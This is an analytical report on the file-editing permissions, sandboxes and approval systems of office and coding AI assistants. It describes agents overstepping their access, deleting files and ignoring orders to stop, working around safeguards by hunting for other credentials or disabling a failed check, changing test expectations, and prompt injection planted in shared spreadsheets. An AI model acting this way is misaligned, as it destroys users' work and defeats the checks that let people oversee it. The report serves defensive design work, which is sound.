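Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* explains that Cowork inherits the user's permissions. It can create and edit files throughout OneDrive, where employees keep their own files in Microsoft's cloud, and SharePoint, where teams keep shared ones. The analyst could ask it to update the workbook, the deck and the memo without opening any of them. Cowork could also edit the old versions of the budget if the analyst can. It cannot reach files stored on the user's device, read encrypted files, or delete anything in OneDrive or SharePoint.

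Microsoft relies on user approval to keep Cowork safe, whereas an assistant with narrower access would rely on its limited scope. Microsoft's *Application card*, which describes Cowork's design and limitations, calls the approval system Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". Cowork pauses before writing a file and shows the user what it plans to do. Prompts for medium-risk and high-risk actions are labeled, and the user can view the technical details. The user can allow the action once, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again", which allows similar actions for the rest of the conversation.

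Microsoft doesn't define "similar". If it means any edit to any file, an analyst who chooses this option when approving a change to the workbook also allows changes to the old budgets. The approval expires when the conversation ends, but the assistant may edit many files before then.

Scheduled tasks weaken approval in another way. Cowork may ask for approval when the user sets up the task, so that the task can run later with nobody watching. An analyst who schedules a weekly forecast update would then be approving edits based on figures that don't exist yet.

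Microsoft lists deleting files among the actions that need approval, but also states that Cowork can't delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint. Both may be true, because Cowork can also operate websites through a browser, and the list seems to cover those actions too, since it includes purchases and cancelled subscriptions. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether Cowork could delete a OneDrive file through OneDrive's website.

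Administrators can exclude particular users from Cowork, turn off individual AI models, restrict plugins and limit spending, but none of these controls confines Cowork to certain folders. To keep it away from the old budgets, the organisation would have to encrypt them or remove the analyst's right to edit them. The second option might be sensible anyway, but it also restricts the analyst.

### Gemini in Google Workspace

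Gemini edits the file the user has open, and usually shows the change first. In Docs, it suggests revisions that the user accepts or rejects. In Sheets, according to Google, it describes the proposed action on a preview card and carries it out when the user clicks Apply. An Undo button remains available until the user makes further changes. Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets* describes how Gemini presents a plan for the user to review for larger jobs. Its sample requests include "Update my budget based on last year's revenue", which Gemini could fulfil by reading last year's figures and changing only the current budget.

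From a document, a user can also ask Gemini to move, rename, copy or share Drive files that aren't open. Google tells users to review these actions before confirming them. Since September 2026, Gemini can also create documents, spreadsheets and presentations while the user is in another app, according to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026).

Neither the help page for Docs nor the September announcement describes Gemini editing an existing file that the user doesn't have open. In the announcement's examples, a request for a document always produces a new one. Gemini can use an existing presentation as a "style reference" without changing it. Gemini may still be able to edit other files, because the only firm limit Google states is that it can't access documents the user can't access.

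Creating a new file avoids overwriting an old one, but people may then open the wrong version. If the analyst asks Gemini for an updated board deck and gets a second deck, a board member might open the first and see outdated figures. Sharing can matter more than editing, because an assistant that can't edit a salary spreadsheet could still share it with the wrong colleague.

The preview cards in the September release cover emails and calendar events, which involve other people. New documents get a lighter check. In *Less switching, more flow*, Daley (2026) describes Gemini saving a first draft to Drive for the user to review there. Daley adds that what Gemini gathers depends on which sources the user selects or an administrator has enabled.

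### What changed during 2026

In March 2025, Google began letting users create files and folders by asking Gemini in Drive's side panel. In July, Google (2025) added the ability to move selected files. On 20 April 2026, Google withdrew both features in an update to the July announcement, without giving a reason. By September 2026, users could again create documents from Drive, using Ask Gemini. Drive also has a "Suggest file moves" button. Google's *Let Gemini organize your files* states that users need Editor access to the files and that Gemini moves nothing without their permission. An administrator who wrote a policy on Gemini in March 2026 would have had to revise it in April and again by September.

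Microsoft's *MC1187799* (2025), a notice to administrators, announced separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents that help users create documents through a chat, with release planned for February 2026. The notice expired on 30 March 2026, but that date applies only to the announcement and doesn't establish whether Microsoft is retiring the agents in late 2026. Organisations that use them would need to check Microsoft's current notices. If Microsoft does retire them, Cowork would still cover much of the same work, since it has built-in skills for the same three file types.

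A change to Claude's approvals probably matters more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is mainly about a coding assistant, but a 22 October update extends the new default to "most Claude apps". From the following week, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans were to start in Auto mode. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

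Anthropic doesn't list the apps. The Claude app is probably among them, because the instructions for its Google connectors mention Auto mode several times. According to those instructions, Claude asks before trashing a file "by default, outside Auto mode". If new sessions now start in Auto mode, many users would have to leave it for that default to apply. Franzen's account of the sidebar in Google's editors predates the update by about two weeks, so the sidebar's default may have changed too.

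### Narrow and broad assistants from the same company

Microsoft and Anthropic each offer both a narrow assistant and a broad one. Edit with Copilot in Word edits only the open document, while Copilot Cowork can edit other files too. The models don't explain the difference. Cowork relies on Anthropic's Claude models for most of its work, and Franzen reports that Microsoft's own editing features inside Office also use Anthropic models. Models from the same family can therefore edit a single document in one product and a whole cloud drive in another.

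The makers seem to base the limit on where the user makes the request. Someone who opens a pane beside a memo expects changes to the memo, whereas someone who gives Cowork a task may expect it to find and change several files. A single rule for all office assistants would ignore this difference. Limiting them all to the open file would make Cowork nearly useless, because its user need not have a file open, while letting them all edit whatever the user can would give an assistant access to the entire drive just to tidy one paragraph.

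The makers also don't consistently require more approval for assistants with more access. Cowork asks before writing files and Edit with Copilot mostly doesn't, which seems sensible because Cowork has more access. But Claude's sidebar in Google Docs is largely confined to one file and, according to Franzen, asks by default, while the connectors can reach the whole account and mostly don't ask in Auto mode.

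Organisations therefore have to decide on each product separately. Anthropic's setting for work across Office apps, for example, is separate from its settings for the Google connectors. A policy that only permits or forbids "Claude" would apply the same rule to both.

A narrow limit can also lead users to a tool with broader access than they need. If Copilot in Word can't edit the board deck, the analyst can turn to Cowork, which can edit everything the analyst can in OneDrive and SharePoint, even if the task involves only the workbook and the deck. Of the six products, Anthropic's Office add-ins come closest to allowing changes to only those two files, but only if the analyst remembers to close the memo.

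## What can go wrong when an assistant can change more files

An agent that can edit the old budgets might change them for several different reasons. The harm depends largely on which file it changes and who reads that file next.

### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic check in its coding assistant, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is an honest mistake about what the agent is acting on, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Another is overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the goal but takes steps the user wouldn't approve. The other two are prompt injection, in which planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task, and a misaligned model that pursues its own goal.

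In the budget example, the assistant makes an honest mistake if it takes last year's final budget for a draft and overwrites it. It overreaches if it recognizes the old versions but updates them anyway to make all the files agree. In a prompt injection, someone plants a line in the shared memo that leads the assistant to change the old versions. A model with its own aim is harder to picture in an office, but it might falsify a spreadsheet that tracks its errors. Anthropic checks every model it releases for this last cause, and wrote that it did not see it in practice.

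In all four cases, the analyst would find old budgets with new figures in them. Renaming the folder to "Filed with the auditors" would probably prevent the honest mistake and might prevent the overreach, but it would do little against planted text. Removing the assistant's right to edit the folder protects those files whatever the cause.

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of incidents, all from coding. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's check would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. Similarly, an analyst who asks an office assistant to "clean up the old budgets" could mean the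 files in their downloads folder, while the assistant starts cleaning up the team's shared drive.

In another logged case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. An assistant can make the same mistake with office files. If finance calls its slides "Q3 board presentation" and sales has a file called "Board deck FINAL", an assistant that searches for "the board deck" may well edit the wrong department's slides.

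In other entries in the log, agents worked around obstacles. One agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Another failed a check before releasing software and tried again with the check switched off. An office assistant might similarly search the analyst's mail for a link with editing rights when it can't open the memo, or remove a validation rule that rejects its figure. An analyst watching might consider either step resourceful.

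Nobody seems to have measured how often office assistants overreach, and the figures for coding agents depend heavily on the test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish overreach from sabotage because an agent that overreaches is still trying to achieve the user's goals. They took 100 real coding sessions, had an AI model continue each one into a situation that invited overreach, and scored the agent's overreach from 1 (lowest) to 10. Three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. About seven in ten continuations scored 1, and a small cluster of higher scores raised the average.

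*SNARE* (2026) reports that 19.51% of harmless coding tasks triggered overreach, but it generated its scenarios to provoke this behaviour. Neither this figure nor the earlier one is a rate for ordinary work. *SNARE* also shows that overreach is easy to miss, because an agent can exceed its authority partway through a task and still complete it. The problem is not limited to one company's models. In the tidy-up test from *Overeager Coding Agents*, three of the four agents deleted an old settings file they should have kept.

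### Files that agents have deleted

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an older set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, Claude deleted a year of notes and the final syllabus for his current course. It had found one wrong page reference but not yet corrected it. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history. This case is the closest to ordinary office work. Tom's Hardware covered it on 6 November 2026 in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. NDTV doesn't describe exactly what access Claude had, but it could evidently delete a syllabus outside the task.

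The role of access is clearer in a case that the AI Incident Database dates to 7 February 2026. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. *I nearly had a heart attack*, in The Indian Express, reports that the agent asked to delete temporary Office files and Davidov agreed. The agent then used the terminal, which gives direct control of the computer's files, to delete a folder holding 15 years of family photos. Futurism quotes the agent's explanation that its script had treated the folder as a separate, empty one. If that is right, the deletion was accidental, and Davidov's approval didn't prevent it because he had agreed only to delete the temporary files.

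Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, first tried an agent called OpenClaw on a test email account, where it worked correctly. When she gave it access to her main Gmail account, it deleted and archived hundreds of messages despite her orders to stop, according to *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a Russian-language news report from 24tv.ua. A trial on a few sample spreadsheets may likewise fail to show how an assistant will behave on a full company drive.

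The largest losses come from coding and servers. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who told a coding agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. The folder of copies contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. While clearing out the folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. The developer's instructions were clear, but the agent could still delete the originals.

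*CRITICAL BUG*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that Google's Antigravity agent, which had access to the terminal, wiped a hard drive in July 2026. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that a coding agent deleted the database and backups of a company called PocketOS. The company's founder said that the coding tool's built-in rules and the project's own rules had both failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished edit of a television season.

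These cases are strong evidence against giving an agent a terminal or a server password to tidy some files. They are weaker evidence about assistants that can edit several documents but delete none, such as Anthropic's Office add-ins. Most also rely on what the user posted online, and people are more likely to post about a catastrophe than about a wrong figure in a table, which they may never notice.

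### What makes a wrong edit costly

Baude knew about the deletion when he came back from lunch. Bad edits that leave a document looking complete are harder to notice. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that better models tend to make this kind of error. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, pairing each editing instruction with its reverse so that a perfect model would reproduce the original. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back into one.

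After 20 edits, the three best models had degraded the documents by 25% on average. About 80% of the damage across all models came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100, so an analyst who found the first few edits perfect could easily stop checking too soon. The weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong, and a wrong number in a table is harder to spot than a missing table.

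These percentages probably overstate the risk for an office assistant in late 2026. The models date from early 2026 or before, and scores for OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. The main test also required models to output whole files, whereas an add-in can change only one cell. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the study as a controlled test of how well models preserve information. The study doesn't estimate how often Copilot damages a document.

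Permission to read many files may make an assistant worse at editing even the one it is supposed to change. In one study, researchers normally gave each model some related documents that it didn't need for the task. When they removed these documents from the tests of four OpenAI models, the final scores rose by roughly 3 to 8 points.

The harm from an error also depends on where it spreads. Suppose a company's revenue is $20 million this year and an analyst wants a forecast based on 4% growth. The assistant mistakenly uses 6%, from an old version of the budget, and forecasts $21.2 million for next year instead of $20.8 million. A staffing model linked to the workbook by formula allows 30% of revenue for pay, so its pay budget is too high as well. If the assistant can edit other files, it also types the wrong revenue figure into three slides of the board deck and two sentences of the memo.

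| Where the error appears | Correct | Wrong | Does correcting the growth rate fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate in the budget workbook | 4% | 6% | Yes |
| Revenue forecast in the workbook | $20.8 million | $21.2 million | Yes |
| Pay budget in the linked staffing model | $6.24 million | $6.36 million | Yes, once the link updates |
| Three slides in the board deck | $20.8 million | $21.2 million | No |
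| Two sentences in the memo | $20.8 million | $21.2 million | No |

Even if the assistant can edit only the workbook, the link carries the wrong figure to the staffing model, but it also carries the correction. The figures typed into the deck and memo need five separate corrections, and the analyst has to know where they are. If the deck said that revenue would grow "strongly", somebody would have to reconsider that word too.

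The copies also make the error look more credible. A director who checks the deck against the memo will find $21.2 million in both. If the assistant had changed only the workbook, the deck would still show the previous forecast, and the mismatch might have led someone to ask about it. When the new figure is right, though, an out-of-date deck is a nuisance. If more people see the 6%, someone is more likely to object that it is implausible, although most will assume that the analyst has checked it.

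Other people may act on the figure before anyone objects. The staffing model now shows an extra $120,000, and a manager might offer two people jobs because of it. Correcting the growth rate would restore the right pay budget but not withdraw the offers. The same mistake in a private workbook would do much less harm.

An assistant that edits many files also has more chances to make a mistake. If it made a serious error in one of every hundred files it edited, and the errors were independent, a twelve-file task would have about an 11% chance of containing at least one serious error. The analyst would also have twelve files to check, and would probably check each less carefully.

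### Where undo and version history fail

Undo works well if the analyst spots the wrong growth rate immediately and has changed nothing else. But Excel, PowerPoint and Word each keep their own list of actions to undo, so the analyst has to find and reverse the change in each application. If they undo it in Excel and forget the memo, colleagues will see two forecasts and may not know which to believe.

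Version history goes back further, but restoring an earlier version usually replaces the whole file. Suppose the assistant changes the memo at ten o'clock and two colleagues rewrite its section on risks before noon. If the analyst restores the version from just before ten, the colleagues' work disappears from the current memo along with the error. The analyst could instead copy the old sentences back by hand, which is easy for two sentences but much harder if the assistant has reworded ten pages that others have since edited.

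Tracked changes avoid some of this, because the analyst can reject the assistant's edits one at a time and keep everyone else's. But tracking has to be on before the assistant starts, and rejecting an edit in the memo doesn't revert the same figure in the deck. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for AI editing of office documents, lists a related problem among its future tests: withdrawing one approved change while keeping another, and recalculating whatever depends on them. Its published results don't cover this.

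The trash protects only files that are moved to it. Davidov's agent bypassed it by deleting the photos through the terminal, and iCloud then synced the changed folders, so the photos disappeared from the cloud drive as well. Davidov recovered them because Apple keeps removed files for 30 days. People notice quickly when 15 years of family photos go missing, but a company may not look for a deleted budget until an audit months later, when a 30-day recovery period would already have expired.

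A backup is of little use if the agent can delete it too. The developer who lost 48,218 files used Git, a version-control system, but the agent destroyed the history stored on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files' contents. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, but Dropbox still had earlier versions of Baude's files. An organisation that relies on version history to make wide editing rights safe should check that the assistant does not have permission to erase it.

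None of these tools changes what people have already read. If the analyst emails the deck on Friday and corrects the file on Monday, any director who saved the attachment still has the wrong forecast. The analyst can send a correction, but must know who received the deck and hope they read the second email. An edit to a private workbook may stay reversible for weeks, while a colleague with the shared memo open could read a wrong figure within seconds. This is a good reason to let the analyst review edits to shared files before anyone else sees them, even in products that make private edits directly.

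### How one shared file can leak others

An assistant that can write to only one file may still disclose the contents of many. Suppose the analyst has the shared memo open and asks the assistant to explain why staff costs are rising. The assistant reads a salary spreadsheet and adds an accurate sentence about the finance director's pay rise. Only three people are allowed to read the spreadsheet, but those three and nine others can read the memo. The assistant has edited only the open file, yet it has disclosed the pay rise to nine people who weren't supposed to know about it.

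An assistant that can edit only the open file can still leak data by copying it from a spreadsheet into a memo, because the limit restricts where the assistant writes but not what it writes. To prevent the leak, the software would have to check that everyone who can read the memo may also read the spreadsheet. Even after that check, somebody may share the memo more widely.

Deleting the sentence may not fully repair the leak either, because colleagues who can view the memo's version history may still find it there. Microsoft's Copilot in Word shows a preview before it adds organisational data to a shared document, which helps because the analyst can check the text before anyone else sees it. But the analyst still has to notice that a plausible sentence contains something confidential.

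*SNARE* describes a similar leak in coding. Researchers asked four agents only to move an old database to a new format. All four opened a settings file in the working folder and copied its production credentials into files they saved. Office assistants handle fewer passwords, but they routinely summarise several sources in one document, and such copying happens when they do.

Moving a file can also expose it, even if its contents don't change. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide from a security company, warns that when Cowork reorganises folders, it can move sensitive content into places where more people can read it. Cowork inherits the user's access, which may include old teams and sites open to the whole organisation.

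PromptArmor therefore recommends reviewing who has access to shared sites before introducing Cowork and regularly afterwards. This is sensible even if an organisation plans to allow editing only in the open file, because most of the leaks described here start with what the assistant is allowed to read.

### Spreadsheets from outside the organisation

Prompt injection becomes more likely when some of what an assistant reads comes from strangers. *Use Claude for Excel*, Anthropic's documentation for its Excel add-in, advises people to use the add-in "only" with "trusted spreadsheets", because files from external sources, such as downloaded templates, vendor files and data imports, can contain hidden instructions. Tests found that in some situations such a file could manipulate Claude into extracting sensitive information, changing important data or taking destructive actions, if Claude could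 act without verification.

The advice is difficult to follow in a finance department. Much of the analyst's work is combining figures from suppliers, banks and other companies, and even a workbook from a trusted colleague may contain data the colleague imported from elsewhere.

Anthropic says that in the add-in, Claude asks the user to confirm risky operations and warns before overwriting existing data. These safeguards may not cover every edit to a linked deck or memo. Even in Excel, the confirmation helps only if the user reads it, and the software may not flag a wrong growth rate as risky.

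Anthropic also recommends starting with a trusted copy of the workbook before asking for wide changes. If planted text leads Claude to damage the copy, the original is still intact. But a copy doesn't prevent a leak, because it contains the same confidential figures. The analyst should also keep the original closed, or at least outside the add-in's reach, because the setting that lets Claude work across files would otherwise let it edit both.

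Under the same setting, text planted in a supplier's spreadsheet might influence Claude's edits to the budget workbook and board deck if they are also open with the add-in active. If the analyst opens the spreadsheet alone, with other sources disconnected, the text can do little more than corrupt a file the supplier already has. Closing the workbook and deck first takes a few seconds and puts them out of Claude's reach, whether or not it recognises the planted text.

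## How coding assistants set the boundary, and what carries over to office work

An analyst who closes the board deck so that Claude can't access it is setting the assistant's boundary by hand, one file at a time. Coding assistants usually draw the boundary around a folder. Renaming a function can mean changing every file that uses it, and running the program often creates more files, so an assistant confined to a single file would be nearly useless for this work.

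The folder normally holds a repository, which is all the files of one software project plus a record of their earlier versions. Most developers keep that record with Git. They save their work as commits, each a snapshot of the whole project, and can compare any two commits using a diff, a line-by-line list of changes.

### Codex: a sandbox and an approval policy

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate controls. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so its limits apply even if the model issues a command that exceeds them.

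OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex's common sandbox and approval settings. In read-only mode, Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace, which is the current folder plus the computer's temporary folders. The danger-full-access mode removes file and network limits. Under the "untrusted" approval policy, Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a known-safe set. Under "on-request", it asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, and "never" turns the prompts off.

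Suppose a developer opens Codex in a folder called "shop", in workspace-write mode with on-request approvals, and asks it to change a tax rate. The rate is in a file inside that folder, so the operating system allows the write and Codex edits the file without prompting the developer. Codex then finds the same rate in a neighbouring project folder called "invoices". The sandbox doesn't allow writes there, so Codex has to request approval. If the developer refuses, the invoices keep the old rate, but the developer knows that a second copy exists.

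| Sandbox mode and approval policy | Edit inside the project folder | Edit outside it |
|---|---|---|
| read-only, on-request | Codex asks | Codex asks |
| read-only, never | Blocked | Blocked |
| workspace-write, on-request | Goes ahead | Codex asks |
| workspace-write, never | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| danger-full-access, never | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Because the controls are separate, a developer who is tired of prompts can turn them off without giving Codex more access. Under workspace-write and "never", Codex can edit the shop but not the invoices. By contrast, if a Copilot Cowork user stops the prompts for a type of action, Cowork can still reach everything the user can edit in OneDrive and SharePoint.

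The sandbox also covers every program that Codex starts, such as Git or a test runner. Limits that apply only to an assistant's own editing tools are much weaker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 77 of them, a rule covered the built-in file tools but not shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the operating system. An agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print its contents with a command instead. An office add-in without a shell doesn't have this loophole, which makes a one-document limit easier to enforce.

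In 41 of the reports, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, or failed to protect files inside it. Many coding tools offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off.

Developers can also widen the workspace by adding folders to it. OpenAI (2026) published settings it uses for its own staff, which rule out full access but add a folder called "development" to the places where its coding assistant, Codex, can write. A folder with that name probably contains many projects, so the boundary may be wider than the project a developer is working on.

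Permission profiles, a newer feature still in beta, allow finer limits. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile can list several folders and mark individual paths within them as "read", "write" or "deny". A rule for a specific path overrides a rule for the folder around it. In the budget example, a profile could let the assistant edit the budget folder but only read the old versions inside it.

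### Claude Code: three tiers of actions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the mode. Claude can read and search files freely. It can create and edit files inside the project folder without review. A separate AI model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the folder, and allows or blocks each action. Anthropic exempts project edits from this review because the developer can examine them afterwards through version control, and because the check would slow down routine work.

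Both agents would therefore change the tax rate in the shop without asking. For the invoices, Codex would ask the developer by default, while Claude Code would normally leave the decision to the reviewer. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the starting mode for most interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

Claude Code still checks some actions inside the project folder. It doesn't automatically approve edits to protected paths, including the folders that hold Git's history and Claude Code's own settings. By default, the reviewer also blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session or discard changes the developer hasn't committed.

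Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the alternatives to auto mode. In Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt. The acceptEdits mode lets Claude edit files in the project folder, and also move and delete them there. In plan mode, Claude studies the project and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit anything until the developer approves. One of the stricter modes refuses every action that the developer hasn't approved in advance. A bypass mode allows almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines.

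Developers can adjust each mode with allow, ask and deny rules. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. In a Codex profile, the rule for the more specific path takes precedence. If a developer approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

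Claude Code's command rules match the text of a command, so a rule against one way of deleting files may miss another. For limits that must hold however a command is written, Anthropic points developers to Claude Code's optional sandbox.

Claude Code also checks where a path actually leads. If a write inside the project folder would pass through a link to somewhere else, auto mode prompts the developer unless an allow rule covers it. This check addresses accidents like deleting original files through Windows junctions. It can't check files that a script opens by itself.

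Other makers also use the project folder as a boundary but treat it differently. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, GitHub Copilot in VS Code asked before editing files in the project, and its built-in tools blocked edits outside it. The built-in tools of Cursor, another code editor, could edit files inside and outside the project without asking, except for those on a list of blocked files that the researchers call "best-effort".

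### Why a whole folder seems safe enough for code

Coding assistants can usually edit a whole folder by default, while many office assistants can edit only a single document. This is probably because the makers of coding tools rely on other protections that come from the way developers already work, rather than because they worry less about mistakes.

Codex checks for one of these protections when it starts. It recommends workspace-write mode if the folder is under version control and read-only mode if not. The analyst's folder of spreadsheets is probably not a Git repository, so by this standard the assistant would start without permission to edit any of them. Claude Code's documented decision process does not include this check. It approves edits in the working folder, but the reason for approving them does not apply if the folder has no version control.

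Even if perfectly enforced, the folder limit also can't prevent harm inside the project, which accounted for 58% of the cases of harm in the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. The other 42% reached beyond the project, to system files, personal files or passwords. Where the outcome was known, 31% of the losses were easy to repair, for instance with Git, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% included something the user never got back. Such reports can't be used to estimate rates in everyday use, but they suggest that version control is a less reliable way to recover work than assumed in the design.

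### Project folders and office drives

A repository has a natural boundary because a program won't run if one of its files is missing, so somebody quickly notices and puts the file where it belongs. Office folders lack this check, and a board deck can be in the wrong folder without triggering an error message.

People tend to sort office files by audience, year or creator. The budget workbook might be in the finance folder, the deck in a folder for the board, and the memo on a team site. If the analyst gives the assistant access to the finance folder, it can edit old budgets that it shouldn't change, but it can't reach the deck or the memo. The smallest folder that contains all three files may be the entire drive.

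Developers have a milder version of this problem. Zhong and colleagues note that programs read settings stored elsewhere, that installation tools write to shared folders, and that people work on several projects at once. OpenAI added support for several repositories in one project when it merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app.

Some office work comes in project folders. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, tested an agent on tasks from consulting, investment banking and law, each with a folder averaging about 166 files. A lawyer's folder for one case might be a sensible unit of permission, like a repository. But a task that changes three of 166 files needs permission to edit far less than the whole folder.

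### Commits, version history and tests

A Git commit records the whole project at one moment. If an agent changes twelve files, the developer can review all the changes in one diff and undo them with one command. Office applications keep a separate version history for each file, so the analyst would have to restore the workbook, the deck and the memo one by one.

Version history has one advantage over Git, because cloud office applications save versions automatically, while Git protects only what the developer has committed. Zhong and colleagues found that 17% of the cases with a known outcome ended in partial loss, and their example is uncommitted work. OpenAI advises developers to start Codex from a clean state and commit often. Version history doesn't depend on such a habit, which most office staff would never keep up.

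Codex's default sandbox also makes Git's folder read-only while leaving the rest of the project writable, so the agent can't easily destroy the version history along with the files.

Diffs are harder to produce for office files than for code. A diff compares lines of plain text, and Hua and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for the binary formats that office applications use or for PDFs with complex layouts. Comparing a spreadsheet cell by cell also needs some care. If the assistant changes the growth rate, two hundred other cells may recalculate, and a list of 201 changes would hide the one the analyst needs to check.

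The largest difference in quality control is testing. Developers write tests, small programs that check whether the software still does what it should. A coding agent can run them after an edit and correct its work if one fails. This protection is imperfect, and Zhong and colleagues describe agents that changed what a test expected when they should have fixed the program. Still, a failed test warns developers without their having to read every line.

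Offices have only partial substitutes. A spreadsheet can check that its totals agree, and a script could compare the revenue figure in the deck with the one in the workbook. Both checks would pass if the assistant used 6% growth everywhere when the right figure was 4%. No test can establish whether a memo is right to call the outlook "strong". These gaps matter more because the errors that Laban and colleagues found in the best models' work are easy to miss.

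### Private copies and live files

Developers normally edit a private copy of the repository. Colleagues get the changes only when the developer pushes them to a shared server, and many teams also require a second person to review them in a pull request. An agent's mistake can therefore stay on one computer without affecting anyone else.

Coding agents can now share some of their changes, too. In auto mode, Claude Code by default lets Claude push to most branches of the repository it is working in, including the main branch, without a permission prompt. It still blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and the server may have stricter rules. Pushing is still a separate action from editing, so a developer can forbid it with one rule and still let Claude edit files.

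Editing a live office file such as the shared memo also shares the change with everyone who has access. A folder on the analyst's own computer may not be private either, because a service such as OneDrive or Dropbox may copy every saved change to everyone who shares the folder. An analyst could easily connect such a folder to an assistant, thinking the files in it are personal copies.

The comparison between code and office documents is probably weakest on the private stage, before anyone else sees an edit. An office could approximate commits and diffs with better software for comparing files. But a private stage would require colleagues to change how they work together, and many of them chose shared documents because they didn't want to pass copies around.

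### Developers and office staff

Developers know how to read a diff, and most know what a deletion command looks like. Coding agents' permission prompts require this kind of knowledge. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file just outside the project, and Codex asked permission to run a shell command that began by testing whether the file existed. Few people in a finance department could work through that command as a developer could.

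Some designers of coding tools don't want to rely on even developers having such knowledge. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that records each file operation with the file's earlier content, so the user can undo it with one command without knowing Git. Since this log covers only changes made through the agent's own tools, OpenDev also takes a hidden Git snapshot at every step that modifies files, and can restore files from it.

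Office staff know the content of their files, which helps them review an assistant's edits. An analyst may not understand a script that rewrites a workbook, but would see at once that a growth rate of 6% is wrong. An office assistant should therefore show "growth rate: 4% to 6%" for review and leave out the tool call that made the change. If the software can describe changes this way, office edits might even be easier to review than code in this respect.

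### Office assistants that already work in folders

Anthropic and OpenAI have both carried the folder design over to office work. Claude Cowork uses the same underlying design as Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, and can read and write local files only in folders the user has connected. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents, spreadsheets and presentations, lets users open a local folder or project in the desktop app. *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, also from OpenAI, advises granting access only to the files the task needs.

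ChatGPT's desktop app uses the boundary from Codex. OpenAI's Chinese-language page *权限* ("Permissions") describes the same permission modes for both. By default, ChatGPT edits files in the current workspace and stops before going beyond it. A developer and an analyst at the same company might therefore work under identical rules, although only the developer's folder is likely to be tracked in Git.

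Anthropic makes up for some of the missing protection. In every mode, Claude Cowork needs the user's permission before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* also recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files. But a deletion prompt covers only part of the danger. In the coding accidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of cases and deleted them in 39%. The prompt would not appear if an assistant replaced last year's figures with this year's, because it would not be deleting anything.

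The same guidance suggests not giving Cowork access to sensitive files "like financial documents". That is prudent, though it would rule out most of the analyst's work. It also tells users to watch for signs such as Claude opening files they didn't mention, rather than expect to check every command. Users can do this during a five-minute task, but not if they walk away while Cowork works, which is its selling point.

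According to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, administrators can list approved locations when their organisation uses Claude Desktop with a third-party provider. Users can then attach only folders inside those locations. The software checks each folder's real location, so a link can't be used to get around the list. Only the user can attach a Windows network drive, by choosing it in the folder picker. Once a folder is attached, Claude can read and change every file in it that the user's own account can reach.

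### What an office version of the project folder would need

An office equivalent would start from a set of files that the user chooses, wherever they are stored. The assistant would edit working copies of these files. When it finished, the user would see all the changes in one list and could accept them or reverse the whole task in one step.

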